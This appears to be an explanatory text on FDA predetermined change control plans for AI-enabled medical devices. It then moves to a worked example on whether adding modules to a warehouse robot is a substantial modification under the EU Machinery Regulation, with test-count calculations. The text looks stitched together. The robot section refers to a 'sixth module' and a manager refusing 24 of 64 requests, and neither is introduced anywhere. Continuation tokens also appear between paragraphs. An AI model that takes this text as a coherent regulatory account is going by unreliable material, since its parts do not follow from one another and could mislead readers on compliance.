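The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers apply for approval of a device and future changes to it at the same time. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the agreed method.

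For a patient monitor that chooses among three alarm algorithms, the original application would cover all three, the rules for choosing and the switches between them. The plan could add a fourth algorithm for a new type of sensor, and specify the test data and the share of emergencies the algorithm must detect. A plan that listed only "further alarm algorithms" would be too vague. Extending the device from adults to newborns would normally need a new application, because plans are meant for changes that keep the device within its authorised use.

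The FDA asks for more detail than the European definitions, which refer to foreseen or planned changes but do not specify how thoroughly the manufacturer must plan them. European manufacturers could sensibly use the American format, since a file with test methods and pass marks is much better evidence of planning than a sentence about possible extensions.

### Adding a sixth module to the robot

Suppose the manufacturer wants to add a module that reads barcodes on pallets. The module does not affect movement, braking or lifting, so adding it should not be a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, even if nobody planned it. The organisation still has to update the inventory, compare the module's assumptions with the others' guarantees and test its switches. The manager now has to accept 40 of 64 requests and refuse the other 24. If the core can keep the new module from taking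 processor time or power that the monitor needs, the braking tests remain valid.

Suppose, by contrast, that a new module lets the robot tow a trailer, and the extra weight increases its stopping distance at full speed beyond the 8 metres that the laser scanner covers. The manufacturer then needs a longer-range scanner and has to change the monitor. If it did not plan for towing, adding the module is very likely a substantial modification, because the risk of a collision rises and the remedy changes the safety control system. The robot would then need a new conformity assessment.

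Towing also raises the number of braking groups from six to twelve. Since the monitor has changed, the old results no longer count, and supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000 takes 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 tests. The manufacturer could instead forbid towing during fast driving. If the existing scanner is good enough at the lower speed and the monitor can stay unchanged, only four new groups need testing, which takes 11,980 tests. The change might then not count as a substantial modification, because it would not require a new protective device.
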